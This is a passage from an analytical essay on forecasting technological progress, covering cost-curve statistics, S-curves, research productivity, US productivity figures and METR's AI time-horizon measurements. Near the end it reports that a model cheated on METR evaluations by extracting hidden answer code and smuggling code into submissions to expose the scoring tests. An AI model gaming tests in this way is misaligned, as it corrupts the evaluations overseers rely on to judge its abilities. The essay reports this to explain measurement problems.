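Exponential improvement is therefore common, and computers differ from beer mainly in how fast they improve. But forecasts that assume a constant growth rate can do well only where there is little acceleration in the strict sense, so their success supports a sceptic who expects steady growth as much as it supports Kurzweil. Farmer and Lafond mention studies of computers over much longer periods that found superexponential improvement, and they suggest that Moore's law may be a good approximation only over 50 years or less. Japanese beer has followed the same kind of cost curve as the transistor, so a steady fall in cost is not evidence of how much a technology will change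 the world.

### How wrong a forecast should be

Most people would extend a trend by drawing a straight line through the logarithm of the cost and assuming that costs will return to the line after any disturbance. Farmer and Lafond instead treat log cost as a *random walk with drift*. Each year it moves by an average amount, the drift, plus a random shock, and the next year's move starts from wherever it ended up. Shocks therefore accumulate instead of fading. If a forecaster estimates the drift from *m* yearly changes and looks *h* years ahead, then

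variance of the error in log cost ≈ *K*² × (*h* + *h*²/*m*)

where *K* is the typical size of a yearly shock. The *h* comes from future shocks. The *h*²/*m* comes from having estimated the drift imperfectly, a mistake that the forecaster repeats in every future year. The two parts are equal when the forecast looks as far ahead as the record goes back. Beyond that point, ignorance of the true trend is the larger source of error.

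Solar modules, for example, cost $0.82 per watt in 2013, with a drift of −0.10 a year, a *K* of 0.15 and 33 yearly changes in the data. Seventeen more years at that drift would bring the price to about 15 cents in 2030. The bracket in the formula is 17 + 17²/33, or about 25.8, so the standard deviation of the error is 0.76. A typical error is then a factor of about 2.1 in either direction, and the chance that modules would cost more in 2030 than in 2013 is about 1%. With only five yearly changes, the bracket would be nearly 75 and the typical error a factor of about 3.7.

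The real errors are larger than this simple formula implies, because good and bad years tend to come in runs. When Farmer and Lafond allow for this, the standard deviation in the solar example rises to about 1.03, and the chance that modules will be more expensive in 2030 rises to about 5%.

They tested the method with 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years, each made from only six years of data. After the correction for runs of good and bad years, the errors grew over time and were distributed about as the theory predicted. Longer records made the forecasts more accurate, as they should if trends are fairly stable. Some technologies did change course abruptly, but not often or sharply enough to make the forecasts unreliable overall.

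Two of Farmer and Lafond's results are less encouraging for extending a rapid trend. Technologies that improve faster also fluctuate more. On their fitted line, a technology whose log cost falls by 0.50 a year has yearly shocks about four times as large as one whose log cost falls by 0.10. Progress also tended to be slightly slower than predicted in forecasts of more than eleven years. Farmer and Lafond warn that they had far less data for forecasts that long, but S-curves would produce errors in the same direction.

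### Why a plateau is hard to see coming

There is a simple formula for how far a logistic curve has departed from the exponential it started on. If *x* is its present level and *K* now stands for its ceiling,

logistic ÷ matching exponential = 1 − *x*/*K*

So the percentage by which the curve is below its early exponential equals the percentage of the ceiling it has reached. It is 10% below at a tenth of the ceiling and 50% below at half the ceiling. The third column of the next table gives this shortfall as a delay, measured in doubling times of the early exponential.

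| Share of ceiling reached | Shortfall | Delay in doubling times | Growth still to come |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 0.01 | 100-fold |
| 10% | 10% | 0.15 | 10-fold |
| 25% | 25% | 0.42 | 4-fold |
| 50% | 50% | 1 | 2-fold |
| 90% | 90% | 3.3 | 1.1-fold |

Suppose a quantity doubles every year at first but levels off at a ceiling. When it reaches a tenth of that ceiling, it is less than two months behind a pure exponential. It is then 10% below the exponential, a gap smaller than an ordinary yearly shock to the price of solar modules, so nobody could reliably detect it in data that noisy. About three years later the quantity is at half its ceiling and a full year behind, and after another three it has almost stopped growing. In practice the slowdown is even harder to detect, because forecasters have to estimate the exponential from the same data, and any early slowing will lower their estimate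 and hide part of the gap.

The same arithmetic makes it just as hard to say where the plateau will be. An S-curve with a ceiling ten times higher would have looked almost the same until recently.

Modis (2011), in *There Will Be No Singularity*, argued that by the "knee" of an exponential, where growth begins to look explosive, the underlying S-curve can have covered at most about 13% of the distance to its ceiling. He concluded that only about one more order of magnitude of growth remains after the knee. But an exponential has no knee, because the point where it seems to shoot upwards depends on the scale of the graph, and a taller axis moves that point later. Modis also argued that a series of S-curves must fit inside a larger S-curve that levels off too.

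Kurzweil accepts that there is a final limit but thinks it is very far away. He calculated from the least matter and energy physically needed to process a bit of information that price-performance could still improve trillions of times over. A physical limit shows what is possible, but not what anyone will find a way to build or be willing to pay for. Even so, the two men looked at the same history of computing and disagreed about the remaining growth by a factor of at least a hundred billion.

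### Solar power, birth rates, aircraft and chips

Some trends have outlasted many predictions of their end, and others have stopped. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander gives examples of both.

Solar power is Alexander's best technological example of a trend that forecasters repeatedly expected to end too soon. A chart by the researcher A. E. Hoekstra compares the growth of solar power with successive editions of the International Energy Agency's yearly *World Energy Outlook*. By his account, each edition expected the amount installed per year to level off, and each time it kept growing at about the same rate as before. Although the agency presents its figures as scenarios that follow from particular policies rather than as pure forecasts, the errors don't look random, because nearly all the figures were too low.

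Solar modules became about 10% cheaper per year on average after 1980, but in the early 2000s prices departed from that trend and rose for a few years because materials had become expensive. Nagy and colleagues, whose solar data ended in 2009, reported that people in the industry expected the rise to be brief, and it was. An analyst who fitted an S-curve at that time would have found an apparent plateau and could easily have mistaken it for a real one.

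Alexander's second example is the United Nations' birth rate projections. He says the UN has repeatedly projected that the fall was about to slow in countries with falling birth rates, but the rates have kept falling at the same pace. A birth rate can't go below zero, so the UN's demographers were right that the fall must eventually slow, but they expected it too early. Alexander thinks the slowdown may have begun in South Korea last year. Birth rates depend on families' choices rather than on engineering, so they are weak evidence of how long technologies improve. They do show that a trend can continue well after experts expect it to slow.

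The airspeed record, by contrast, has stood at about 3,500 km/h since 1976. Until then, aircraft designers had moved from propellers to jets and then to faster kinds of jet, and each new technique took over as the previous one reached its limits. This is the chain of S-curves that Kurzweil describes. Alexander's explanation for why it ended is that nobody had enough economic or political reason to develop the next technique. So a chain of S-curves can end even when engineers could extend it, if too few people want the result.

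Moore's law lasted much longer than a single technique would have. *The real cost of sequencing*, a paper on the computing needed for genetic data, describes such laws as the sum of many S-curves from separate innovations, and notes that chipmakers used Moore's law to plan their research. The law was thus partly a target, and companies had a reason to spend whatever it took to meet it. They spent heavily, since the cost of a chip factory doubled about every four years, according to Rock's law. Airlines and air forces had no such reason to keep buying faster planes.

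Transistor counts continued to rise after 2019, the latest date Kurzweil gave for the end of Moore's law, but people disagree about how fast they must rise for the law to still hold. Kurzweil would say that this doesn't matter, because he measures calculations per dollar, which a new technique can continue to increase. That defence is legitimate if he fixes the measure in advance, as he did in 2001. It would be much weaker if he could switch to a measure that was still rising whenever one levelled off.

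In both technological trends that lasted, buyers wanted more of the product as it became cheaper, and their purchases paid for further improvement. For aircraft, the demand for extra speed ran out first. This fits Wright's law better than the idea that technology improves simply because time passes. It also means a forecaster can learn more by asking who will pay for the next stage, and why, than by studying the curve.

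### Which trends get into the records

Alexander's collection, which he calls a hall of fame for misidentified sigmoids, contains only cases in which people predicted a plateau too early. The countries in the birth-rate example, for instance, are ones where the decline continued. The collection leaves out correct predictions that a trend would flatten, so it can't show how often such predictions fail, nor was it meant to. Airspeed appears in the same essay only to illustrate what an S-curve looks like.

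The statistical tests are much better, but their samples also favour trends that lasted. Nagy and colleagues included every technology they could find with at least ten unbroken years of cost and production data. Products that failed within a few years could not qualify, and people are less likely to keep careful records of products that disappoint. Production rarely fell much for anything in the database, as the researchers acknowledge, but products in the wider economy go out of use all the time.

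Farmer and Lafond's selection is more direct. To decide which technologies were improving, they looked at each complete series, including the years they would then try to forecast. A forecaster in the past couldn't have done that. Someone hopeful about nuclear power at the start of its record couldn't have known that it would be excluded, and expert forecasts of American nuclear costs were too low by a factor of about three for several decades. Farmer and Lafond say that adding or removing data doesn't change their basic results, which is reassuring about the method, but the results still apply mainly to technologies that we already know improved.

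The sample is also concentrated in one industry and one period. About three quarters of the 53 technologies are chemicals or metals. Many of their data series stop in the early 1970s because they come from a 1972 Boston Consulting Group book. These series cover decades of rapid industrial growth and end just before the 1973 oil crisis, which made many chemicals more expensive to produce.

The 13 excluded technologies, one in five of the original 66, give a rough idea of how much the selection matters. They include petrol, sugar, maize, nuclear power and crude oil. Some may have been improving too slowly or erratically for a short record to show it. All 13 had lasted long enough for someone to compile at least eight years of costs, so the failure rate must be higher among all the technologies that people once had hopes for.

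## Statistics on whether progress is slowing

Cost curves show how much a technology improved but not how much work the improvement took, so sceptics who try to document a slowdown often divide progress by the people or money behind it. Others look for a slowdown in economy-wide figures, especially American productivity statistics, where faster technological progress should eventually show up.

### More researchers for the same growth

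Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, split growth into two factors:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

Research productivity is the amount of growth each researcher produces. The economists counted researchers by dividing research spending by the wage of a skilled worker, so that pay rises wouldn't look like extra researchers.

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" reports rising research effort and falling research productivity in nearly every area it examines. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years, but each doubling came to need more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research on corn and soybean seeds grew more than twentyfold between 1969 and 2009 without any lasting rise in the growth of yields. Drug research grew about ninefold between 1970 and 2014, while research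 productivity, measured by new drugs approved, fell by a factor of five. For the American economy as a whole, research effort has grown 23-fold since the 1930s and research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41. Productivity fell by more than effort rose because economic growth also fell by a little under half.

Research productivity can fall even while a technology improves at a steady rate. Suppose 100 researchers improve a technology by 2% a year, and maintaining that pace takes 4% more researchers each year. After about seventeen and a half years, it takes 200 researchers to produce the same 2% annual improvement, so research productivity has halved, from 0.02 percentage points of growth per researcher to 0.01. Data on the technology alone would show only steady exponential growth.

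What happens next depends on the number of researchers. A common way to model this is

growth rate = *c* × *S* ÷ *A*ᵝ

where *S* is the number of researchers, *A* is the level of technology, *c* is a constant and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. In the example β is 2, because effort has to grow twice as fast as technology. If the number of researchers stops growing, the growth rate *t* years later is 2% ÷ (1 + 0.04*t*). It falls to 1% after 25 years and 0.5% after 75. Technology used to double every 35 years, and the next doubling takes 75. There is no ceiling in this model, so technology keeps improving forever, but more and more slowly.

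So Bloom and colleagues' result shows what has kept progress going, not that progress has slowed. Sceptics about premise 2 (that the speed-up will continue) often give no reason to expect a slowdown, and this result offers them one. But they still have to argue that research effort will stop growing. That is plausible for human researchers, whose numbers can't outgrow the population forever, but much less clear if machines start doing the research.

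In Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, the economist Brad DeLong asks why we should expect each researcher to produce a constant *percentage* improvement, the benchmark by which ideas are getting harder to find. The choice of benchmark matters greatly for chips. Twenty doublings in 40 years multiply the number of transistors on a chip by about a million, so each doubling now adds about a million times as many transistors as it did at the start. Even with 18 times as many researchers, the number of transistors added per researcher has risen more than 50,000-fold. But people who extrapolate Moore's law are extrapolating a percentage, so the percentage benchmark is the right one for judging whether that growth can last.

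The numerator can also miss some progress. If drug companies put more effort into making medicines safer, a count of approvals would show research productivity falling even though patients had gained. Productivity could also fall within every product line but not overall, if researchers leave exhausted lines for new ones. To check this, Bloom and colleagues also measured research productivity at companies, which can move researchers between products, and found that it was falling at most of them too.

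### Innovations per head

In *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation* (2005), the physicist Jonathan Huebner took 7,198 events since the end of the Dark Ages from a published history of science and technology and divided the number in each year by the world's population. The result rose until the nineteenth century and then fell, even though education improved and scientists invented the computer. His fitted curve peaks in 1873. By 2024, it falls below three innovations a year per billion people, which was the highest rate of the Dark Ages.

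Huebner expected innovation per head to follow a bell curve if technology has an economic limit, and to rise exponentially if it doesn't. He fitted the bell curve and took the area under it to be everything worth inventing. He calculated that the world had reached 85% of this limit in 2004 and would reach 90% in 2018 and 95% in 2038. But innovation per head can also fall for centuries without any limit if ideas get harder to find, as in the model above, so the 85% is a result of the curve Huebner chose. He allowed that the limit might lie in the human brain rather than in technology, in which case AI or genetic engineering could raise it.

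Dividing by population also hides how much people were still inventing. The next table is calculated from Huebner's formula and rounded population figures.

| Year | World population | Innovations per billion people per year | Innovations per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1873 | 1.3 billion | 16 | 21 |
| 1980 | 4.4 billion | 9 | 41 |
| 2004 | 6.4 billion | 5 | 34 |
| 2024 | 8.0 billion | 3 | 23 |

On Huebner's own curve, the world produced about twice as many innovations in 1980 as in 1873. Even in the "Dark Ages" of 2024, it would produce slightly more than in 1873. The total matters more for the pace of technology than the rate per person because, as in Kremer's model, everyone can use an idea once somebody has had it. Huebner defended dividing by population as cautious, since dividing by world GDP per head, which grew 9.6-fold in the twentieth century while population grew 3.8-fold, would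 have made the decline two and a half times steeper. That is true, but it also shows that the result depends heavily on the denominator, because almost any series declines if we divide it by something that grows fast enough.

*Entering a dark age of innovation* (Adler, 2005) collected replies from several people in the field. Kurzweil called the list of events arbitrary. The nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler proposed tracking capabilities instead, such as the speed of transport or the cost of computation, and said that only some have followed exponential trends. John Smart, who studied accelerating change, thought that innovation was increasingly happening inside machines, where nobody counts it. The design and supply chain of a modern car, for example, involve a huge amount of computation that no historian would list. Huebner answered that an innovation is probably minor if the people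 who chronicle technology don't notice it.

Kurzweil's complaint is too strong. The Adam Smith Institute's *Are we innovating less?* reports that Woodley later found a correlation of 0.865 between Huebner's index and one from Charles Murray's book *Human Accomplishment*. The list clearly isn't random, although two historians may agree because they learned the same canon. Smart's objection is harder to dismiss, but if hidden innovation were large, it should make the economy more productive, which we can check.

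Another objection is that the world's population grew fastest in poor countries, where few people had the chance to invent anything. Modis (2005), in *Discussion of Huebner Article*, frames the issue as a fall in the proportion of people who produce innovations, rather than in what each innovator achieves. Huebner anticipated this objection by also counting American patents per American, which peaked in 1916. Bailey (2005), in *Creative Accounting*, reports that this rate halved between 1915 and 1985 but was back to 75% of its peak by 1999.

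The recovery continued, and in 2019 the US patent office granted about 167,000 patents for inventions to American residents, or roughly 510 per million people. None of Huebner's ten-year averages reached 400, so his bell curve for patents doesn't fit the newer data. Changes in patent law and in companies' legal strategies also affect the count, so the higher rate doesn't show that Americans have become more inventive than they were in Edison's day, and the earlier fall was weak evidence of decline.

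A newer dataset suggests the opposite of Huebner's. In *Innovation and Development over the (Very) Long Run*, Buera, Kornejew and colleagues (2026) used language models to identify 54,079 innovations from English Wikipedia. The dataset ends in 1999 because some later innovations may not have articles yet. They find that innovations per head have risen enormously worldwide over the very long run, and in the United States for two centuries. But the figure has stagnated in Britain since the first industrial revolution, and it fell in Germany and France after the Second World War. A historian who looked mainly at Europe could therefore reasonably report a decline.

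Wikipedia's editors have biases and may well write more about a 1980s microchip than an 1880s loom. Buera and colleagues checked their counts against patents, but only for 1960 to 1999 and mainly to see whether some countries were over-represented. These checks support their comparisons between countries but provide little evidence on whether the rise over earlier centuries is real.

### Disruptive papers and patents

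*Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time* (Park, Leahey and Funk, 2023) uses citations to measure how disruptive a work is. Suppose ten later papers cite a certain paper or its sources. Six cite only the paper, which suggests that it made its sources obsolete. Two cite both, which suggests that it built on them. The other two cite only the sources. The paper's score is (6 − 2)/10, or 0.4, on a scale from −1 (purely consolidating) to 1 (purely disruptive).

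The researchers calculated this score for 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents, using citations from the first five years. The average fell by between 92% and 100% for papers from 1945 to 2010, depending on the field, and by between 79% and 92% for patents from 1980 to 2010. The number of *highly* disruptive works stayed about the same throughout, although newspapers widely reported the decline as proof that science was slowing down. As with Huebner, the average declined because the denominator grew, in this case through an increase in less disruptive work.

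The decline in the average may be largely an artefact. In *Dataset artefacts are the hidden drivers of the declining disruptiveness in science*, Holst and colleagues (2024) noticed that a paper with no recorded references gets the maximum score once anyone cites it, because no later paper can be recorded as also citing its sources. Missing references are much more common for older papers, often because the database is incomplete. Plotting software had left these papers out of the original study's histograms, which made the problem hard to see. When Holst and colleagues removed them from the data, the decline essentially disappeared.

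Macher, Rutzer and Weder found a related fault in the patent data, which lacked citations to patents granted before 1976. Adding the missing citations made the decline much smaller. Others have pointed out that reference lists have grown longer, which by itself makes later papers more likely to cite a work together with its sources. Park, Leahey and Funk replied in 2025 that the decline remains when they account for papers without references. The dispute isn't over, but a result that depends this much on how the database treats missing references gives the sceptics little support.

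### Total factor productivity

Economists can measure what technology does for output instead of counting ideas. Total factor productivity, or TFP, is the part of output that measured inputs don't explain. Suppose output grows by 3% a year, the stock of machines and buildings by 4%, and hours worked by 1%. If a third of income goes to capital and two thirds to labour, input growth accounts for 4/3 + 2/3 = 2 percentage points of output growth. The remaining percentage point is TFP growth.

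The economist Robert Gordon built the best-known case for a slowdown on this measure, in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016). His estimates for the United States are:

| Period | TFP growth per year |
|---|---|
| 1920–1970 | 1.9% |
| 1970–1994 | 0.6% |
| 1994–2004 | 1.0% |
| 2004–2014 | 0.4% |

Gordon explains the slowdown by arguing that a few great inventions of the late nineteenth century, such as electricity and the internal combustion engine, transformed nearly every part of life, which could happen only once. Computers produced a second, smaller burst after 1994 that lasted a decade. *Draft for comment*, an essay on stagnation, contrasts his view with that of the economist Tyler Cowen. Gordon thinks the slowdown is natural and likely to last. Cowen agrees that America has used up its easy gains but expects progress to recover eventually.

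This is the sceptics' strongest evidence of an actual slowdown. It concerns the growth rate, excludes the contributions of capital and labour, and covers the decades in which computing improved fastest. Anyone who says that technology as a whole has been accelerating since 1970 has to explain why output per unit of input grew at less than half its earlier rate.

One explanation for the slowdown is that statisticians miss the gains. Google's chief economist, Hal Varian, has argued that official figures don't capture what Silicon Valley produces. They surely miss some of it, since a phone that replaces a camera, a map and a record collection can reduce measured output. But statisticians in 1920 also missed much of the benefit of electric light and clean water, so mismeasurement explains the slowdown only if it has got worse.

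More fundamentally, TFP growth can fall even when technological progress hasn't slowed, because TFP is a leftover that includes everything economists failed to measure, such as idle factories in a recession and workers moving from farms to better-paid jobs in cities. Gordon's figures also describe only one country, which was already rich, whereas China grew very fast in the same decades, largely by adopting existing technology.

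### Nordhaus's tests

According to Gulf News' *Robot-driven super productivity still a fantasy*, economists disagree because they trust different data series. Pessimists cite decades of sluggish productivity growth, while optimists reply that exponential growth in computing will dwarf everything before it. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), the economist William Nordhaus looks for observations that could distinguish between the two views. He starts from the fact that the cost of a standard computation fell by an average of 53% a year between 1940 and 2014, then asks under what conditions this decline would make the whole economy grow faster and faster.

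The answer depends on the *elasticity of substitution* between information capital (computers and software) and other inputs, such as labour. It measures how readily producers replace one input with another when their relative prices change. If it is below 1, cheaper computing eventually stops speeding up growth, because the inputs that computers can't replace limit output. If it is above 1, producers use more and more computing, which helps produce still more, and growth has no upper bound. Nordhaus simulated an economy with a fixed labour force, an elasticity of 1.25 and capital that improves by 10% a year. After about 70 years, growth exceeded the range of his chart.

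*Failed Singularity Model*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, points out that the rate of innovation in this simulation never changes. The economy still accelerates. A sceptic who shows that technology is improving at a steady rate has therefore refuted premise 1 (that technology has been speeding up) without ruling out an explosion.

Nordhaus derived six tests from the model and applied them to American data up to about 2015.

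| What he measured | Sign of an approaching singularity | What he found |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution between capital and labour | Above 1 | Close to 1, on an uncertain side |
| Productivity growth | Rising | Highest in the 1950s; 1.0% a year in 2000–14 |
| Capital's share of income | Rising | Up by nearly half a percentage point a year since 2000 |
| Capital stock relative to output | Rising faster and faster | Falling slowly since 1960 |
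| Information capital's share of all capital | Rising towards 100% | Rising, though the share of computers has slipped |
| Productivity outside information technology | Rising, if statisticians are missing gains from computers | No broad rise |

He scored two tests as weakly positive and the other four as negative or ambiguous. He then extended the trends in the two positive tests to see what they implied. In his simulation, growth passes 20% a year, his threshold for a singularity, when capital receives about 80% of income. At the recent rate, capital's share would reach that level around 2100, give or take 20 years. The trend in information capital would take more than a century to reach the same level.

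Nordhaus also tested whether consumers spend a growing share of their money on the goods whose prices are falling fastest. If they did, those sectors would come to dominate and raise overall growth. Across 89 categories of spending since 1929, he found a slight tendency in the opposite direction, which slowed growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year.

These tests are much better than a general impression of the pace of change, because Nordhaus said what each side should expect before looking at the numbers. They are less useful for dating a singularity. *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, asks whether they are a good test of forecasts about AI, and there are reasons to doubt that they are. The model's results depend on the elasticity, which is the quantity the data constrain least. The elasticity could also change, because software that can do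 most of a job replaces workers far more easily than software that can only do the accounts. Extrapolating the capital share from 2000–2015 assumes no such change. If AI advanced suddenly, the tests could turn positive only shortly before growth took off, or after it had started.

Nordhaus hoped the tests would be kept up to date and made the data and code public when the paper came out in a journal (Nordhaus 2021), but nobody seems to have published an update of all six. One test, whether capital's share of income is rising, is easy to follow in official statistics. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put labour's share of income in American business outside farming at 53.8% in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since its records began in 1947. Capital's share has therefore kept rising, as the singularity view predicts, although housing costs, market power and the way statisticians classify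 business owners' income have also affected it.

### The American figures for 2025

American productivity growth picked up in 2025. The Bureau of Labor Statistics estimated that output per hour in business outside farming grew at an annual rate of 4.1% in the second quarter and 4.9% in the third. However, output per hour in the third quarter was only 1.9% higher than a year earlier. Quarterly rates vary so much that the same year can look exceptional or ordinary depending on which figures are used.

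In February 2026 the economist Erik Brynjolfsson argued in the *Financial Times* that the gains from AI had begun to appear. The government had just revised its estimate of job growth in 2025 sharply downwards, while output had held up well. He estimated that productivity had grown by about 2.7% over the year, compared with an average of 1.4% over the previous decade. In his view, companies that adopt a new general-purpose technology spend years reorganising, during which productivity suffers, before they benefit.

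The timing fits Brynjolfsson's explanation, but several other causes would have produced similar numbers. Companies that hired too many people after the pandemic could now expand without hiring. Building data centres also raises output per hour, since workers with more equipment produce more. That gain comes from investment in AI rather than from AI making work more efficient, and TFP is designed to exclude it. His explanation would gain support if productivity rose most in the industries that use AI most, and if TFP rose along with output per hour.

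Even if AI explains all of the 2.7% growth, that rate isn't unprecedented. American output per hour grew by nearly 3% a year for about a decade from the mid-1990s and then slowed again. Gordon attributes the faster growth to computers. An observer in 2000 could have used better data to make much the same case for an approaching transformation.

### What would demonstrate a slowdown or an acceleration

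Chip density, patents per head and total factor productivity (TFP) are all reasonable measures, but they track different things, and each camp can find a series that supports its view. A convincing demonstration therefore requires choosing the measure before seeing the results. The claim must also concern growth rates rather than absolute gains.

The measure then needs to be adjusted for inputs. The chips that Bloom and colleagues studied improved at the same rate for decades, which tells us how powerful chips have become. To judge how long the improvement can last, we also need to know that sustaining it took 18 times as many researchers. People who believe progress is accelerating have to make the same adjustment, since even in Kurzweil's own model of computing, the acceleration came entirely from rising spending.

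The length of the window matters as much. If productivity growth typically varies by about 1.5 percentage points from year to year, the average of *n* years has a standard error of about 1.5/√*n*. It therefore takes about nine years to distinguish a lasting rise of one percentage point from chance at the usual standard of two standard errors. The window must also be fixed in advance, because moving its start changes the answer. Nordhaus's figure for productivity growth is 1.0% a year for 2000–14, while Gordon's is 0.4% for 2004–14. They used different sources, but Nordhaus's window also includes the last years of the computer boom.

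The last requirement is to test the claim on data that nobody had seen when it was made. Huebner's patent curve failed such a test within 15 years. A sceptic could predict now that American TFP growth will average less than 1% a year from 2026 to 2035, and a believer could predict more than 2%. Anything in between would support neither. Nordhaus's tests could be repeated sooner, since his code is public and a decade of figures has accumulated since his data ended.

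## Measured trends in AI capability

AI can show up in productivity statistics only after companies use it. For earlier evidence, researchers measure the AI systems themselves, which is harder than measuring chips because capability has no natural unit. They long relied on benchmarks, sets of test questions with known answers. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes how models soon answer nearly everything on a benchmark correctly, and researchers then write a harder one whose scores they can't compare with the old ones. Benchmarks therefore produce many short trends that researchers can't join into a long one.

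### Human time as a yardstick

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, can plot AI progress over a long period because it measures the difficulty of every task in the same unit, the time a skilled person needs to complete it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) uses 170 tasks, most of them in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Picking out the shell script from four file names takes about three seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and rewriting part of a trading program to run 30 times faster on graphics chips takes eight hours.

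To get these times, METR hired professionals with an average of about five years' experience and timed more than 800 attempts, or 2,529 hours of work. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. (For 21 tasks METR had no human times and used its researchers' estimates.) Each AI model then tried each task about eight times, and a program scored the attempts. Kwa and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to each model's successes and failures:

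chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵝ)

Here *t* is the length of the task, β measures how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer, and *h* is the model's 50% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. If *h* is one hour and β is 0.86, the model has an 80% chance of completing a 12-minute task, a 20% chance on a five-hour task and a 14% chance on an eight-hour task.

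The last step is to plot the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fit a straight line, which corresponds to exponential growth in the horizon. The horizon was two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, and 110 minutes for o3, released in April 2025. The fitted doubling time was 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, which AI usually finishes several times faster. It measures the length of tasks, not an amount of intelligence. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, extend the trend to 2030 and conclude that AI will then be roughly 5,000 times more capable than GPT-4, but the 5,000-fold growth would be in task length. A working year is about 2,000 hours, yet nobody would call an engineer who can finish a year-long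 project 2,000 times as capable as one who can finish an hour-long project.

### The series since GPT-4

In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks, called Time Horizon 1.1. The table shows some of those results and two later ones.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
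| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | tested March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

On 3 March METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake, which lowered its time-horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%. The first four figures predate the correction, so Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon may be closer to four and a quarter hours.

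Changing the tasks affected some models' horizons more than the correction did. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes on the old set. Kwa and colleagues trust the slope of the line more than any single horizon, because a batch of tasks that happens to be easy for AI raises every model's horizon together. But the slope also changed, with a doubling time since 2023 of 165 days on the old set and 131 on the new one. Adding long tasks mainly affects the estimates for the newest models, which can change the line's slope as well as raise it.

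### The fit window decides the forecast

METR's January figures include three doubling times, depending on where the fit begins. A horizon of one working month (167 hours) is 3.8 doublings from Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours. Reaching it would take about 11 months at the rate since 2024, 16 months at the rate since 2023 and just over two years at the full-series rate. A horizon of one working year is 7.4 doublings away.

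| Fit begins in | Doubling time | Growth per year | Working month reached | Working year reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold | February 2028 | January 2030 |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold | June 2027 | September 2028 |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold | January 2027 | November 2027 |

The fits diverge more the further they are extrapolated. Although they describe the same models, the fastest and slowest fits give dates 13 months apart for the working month and 26 months apart for the working year.

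A believer can fairly argue that the rate since 2024 best describes current methods, but a sceptic can reply that it rests on few models. Kwa and colleagues had only seven leading models for their 2024–2025 fit and had low confidence in the result. Calculated error margins don't resolve the disagreement either. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, extrapolates trends fitted from 2019 and from 2023 and resamples the models 10,000 times to get a range of dates. That range accounts for the choice of models but not the choice of tasks. The paper also excludes every model with a horizon above 16 hours, following METR's warning about such figures. Excluding models because they scored high tends to flatten the fitted trend.

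Doubling times are shorter in the later windows, which is acceleration in the strict sense. But when METR compared curves for models released up to March 2025, an exponential fitted much better than a hyperbola, in which the growth rate keeps rising. Both findings could be right if growth switched from one steady rate to a faster one around 2024, which would be a jump like those Hanson saw in economic history. The choice of curve is also open to dispute. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-curve to METR's data and found that its inflection point had already passed.

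### Running out of long tasks

To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs tasks that the model can do and tasks that it can't. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so few remained that could show the limit of its ability. METR's confidence interval for that model runs from 5 to 66 hours. That range spans 3.7 doublings, almost as many as it takes to go from 12 hours to a working month. At the fast rate, a model that started at 66 hours would reach a working month in four months, while one that started at 5 hours would need 15. Lee concludes that we can't tell whether the apparent acceleration of early 2026 was real or a statistical artefact.

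When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, in May, it noted that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The next month, METR (2026) reported that it had detected cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol more often than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In another, it hid code in its interim submissions to reveal the tests that METR would use to score it. The model's estimated time horizon was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored these attempts.

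The highest of these values is 24 times the lowest, or about four and a half doublings, which is more than a year of progress at the fast rate. The difference depends on which scoring rule is used. Each rule is defensible, because a model that cheats on a task hasn't shown whether it can do the work. A few disputed results would matter much less if there were plenty of harder tasks.

METR has since changed what it measures. In September, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks, including a contest to train a small language model quickly, to help judge whether the model would dramatically speed up research at Anthropic, its developer. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's newest update, appeared in November, and its full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's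 *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks that it estimates would take people far longer. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at rating philosophical arguments.

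### What the tasks leave out

Most of METR's tasks come with clear instructions and a program that checks the answer, and they don't require working with anyone else. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin concludes that the time horizon provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace many knowledge workers.

The bias probably favours AI, because METR has mostly measured the kind of work that reinforcement learning improves most. Companies have improved their models at coding and mathematics largely through this method, which rewards a model for good results and works best when a computer can check them.

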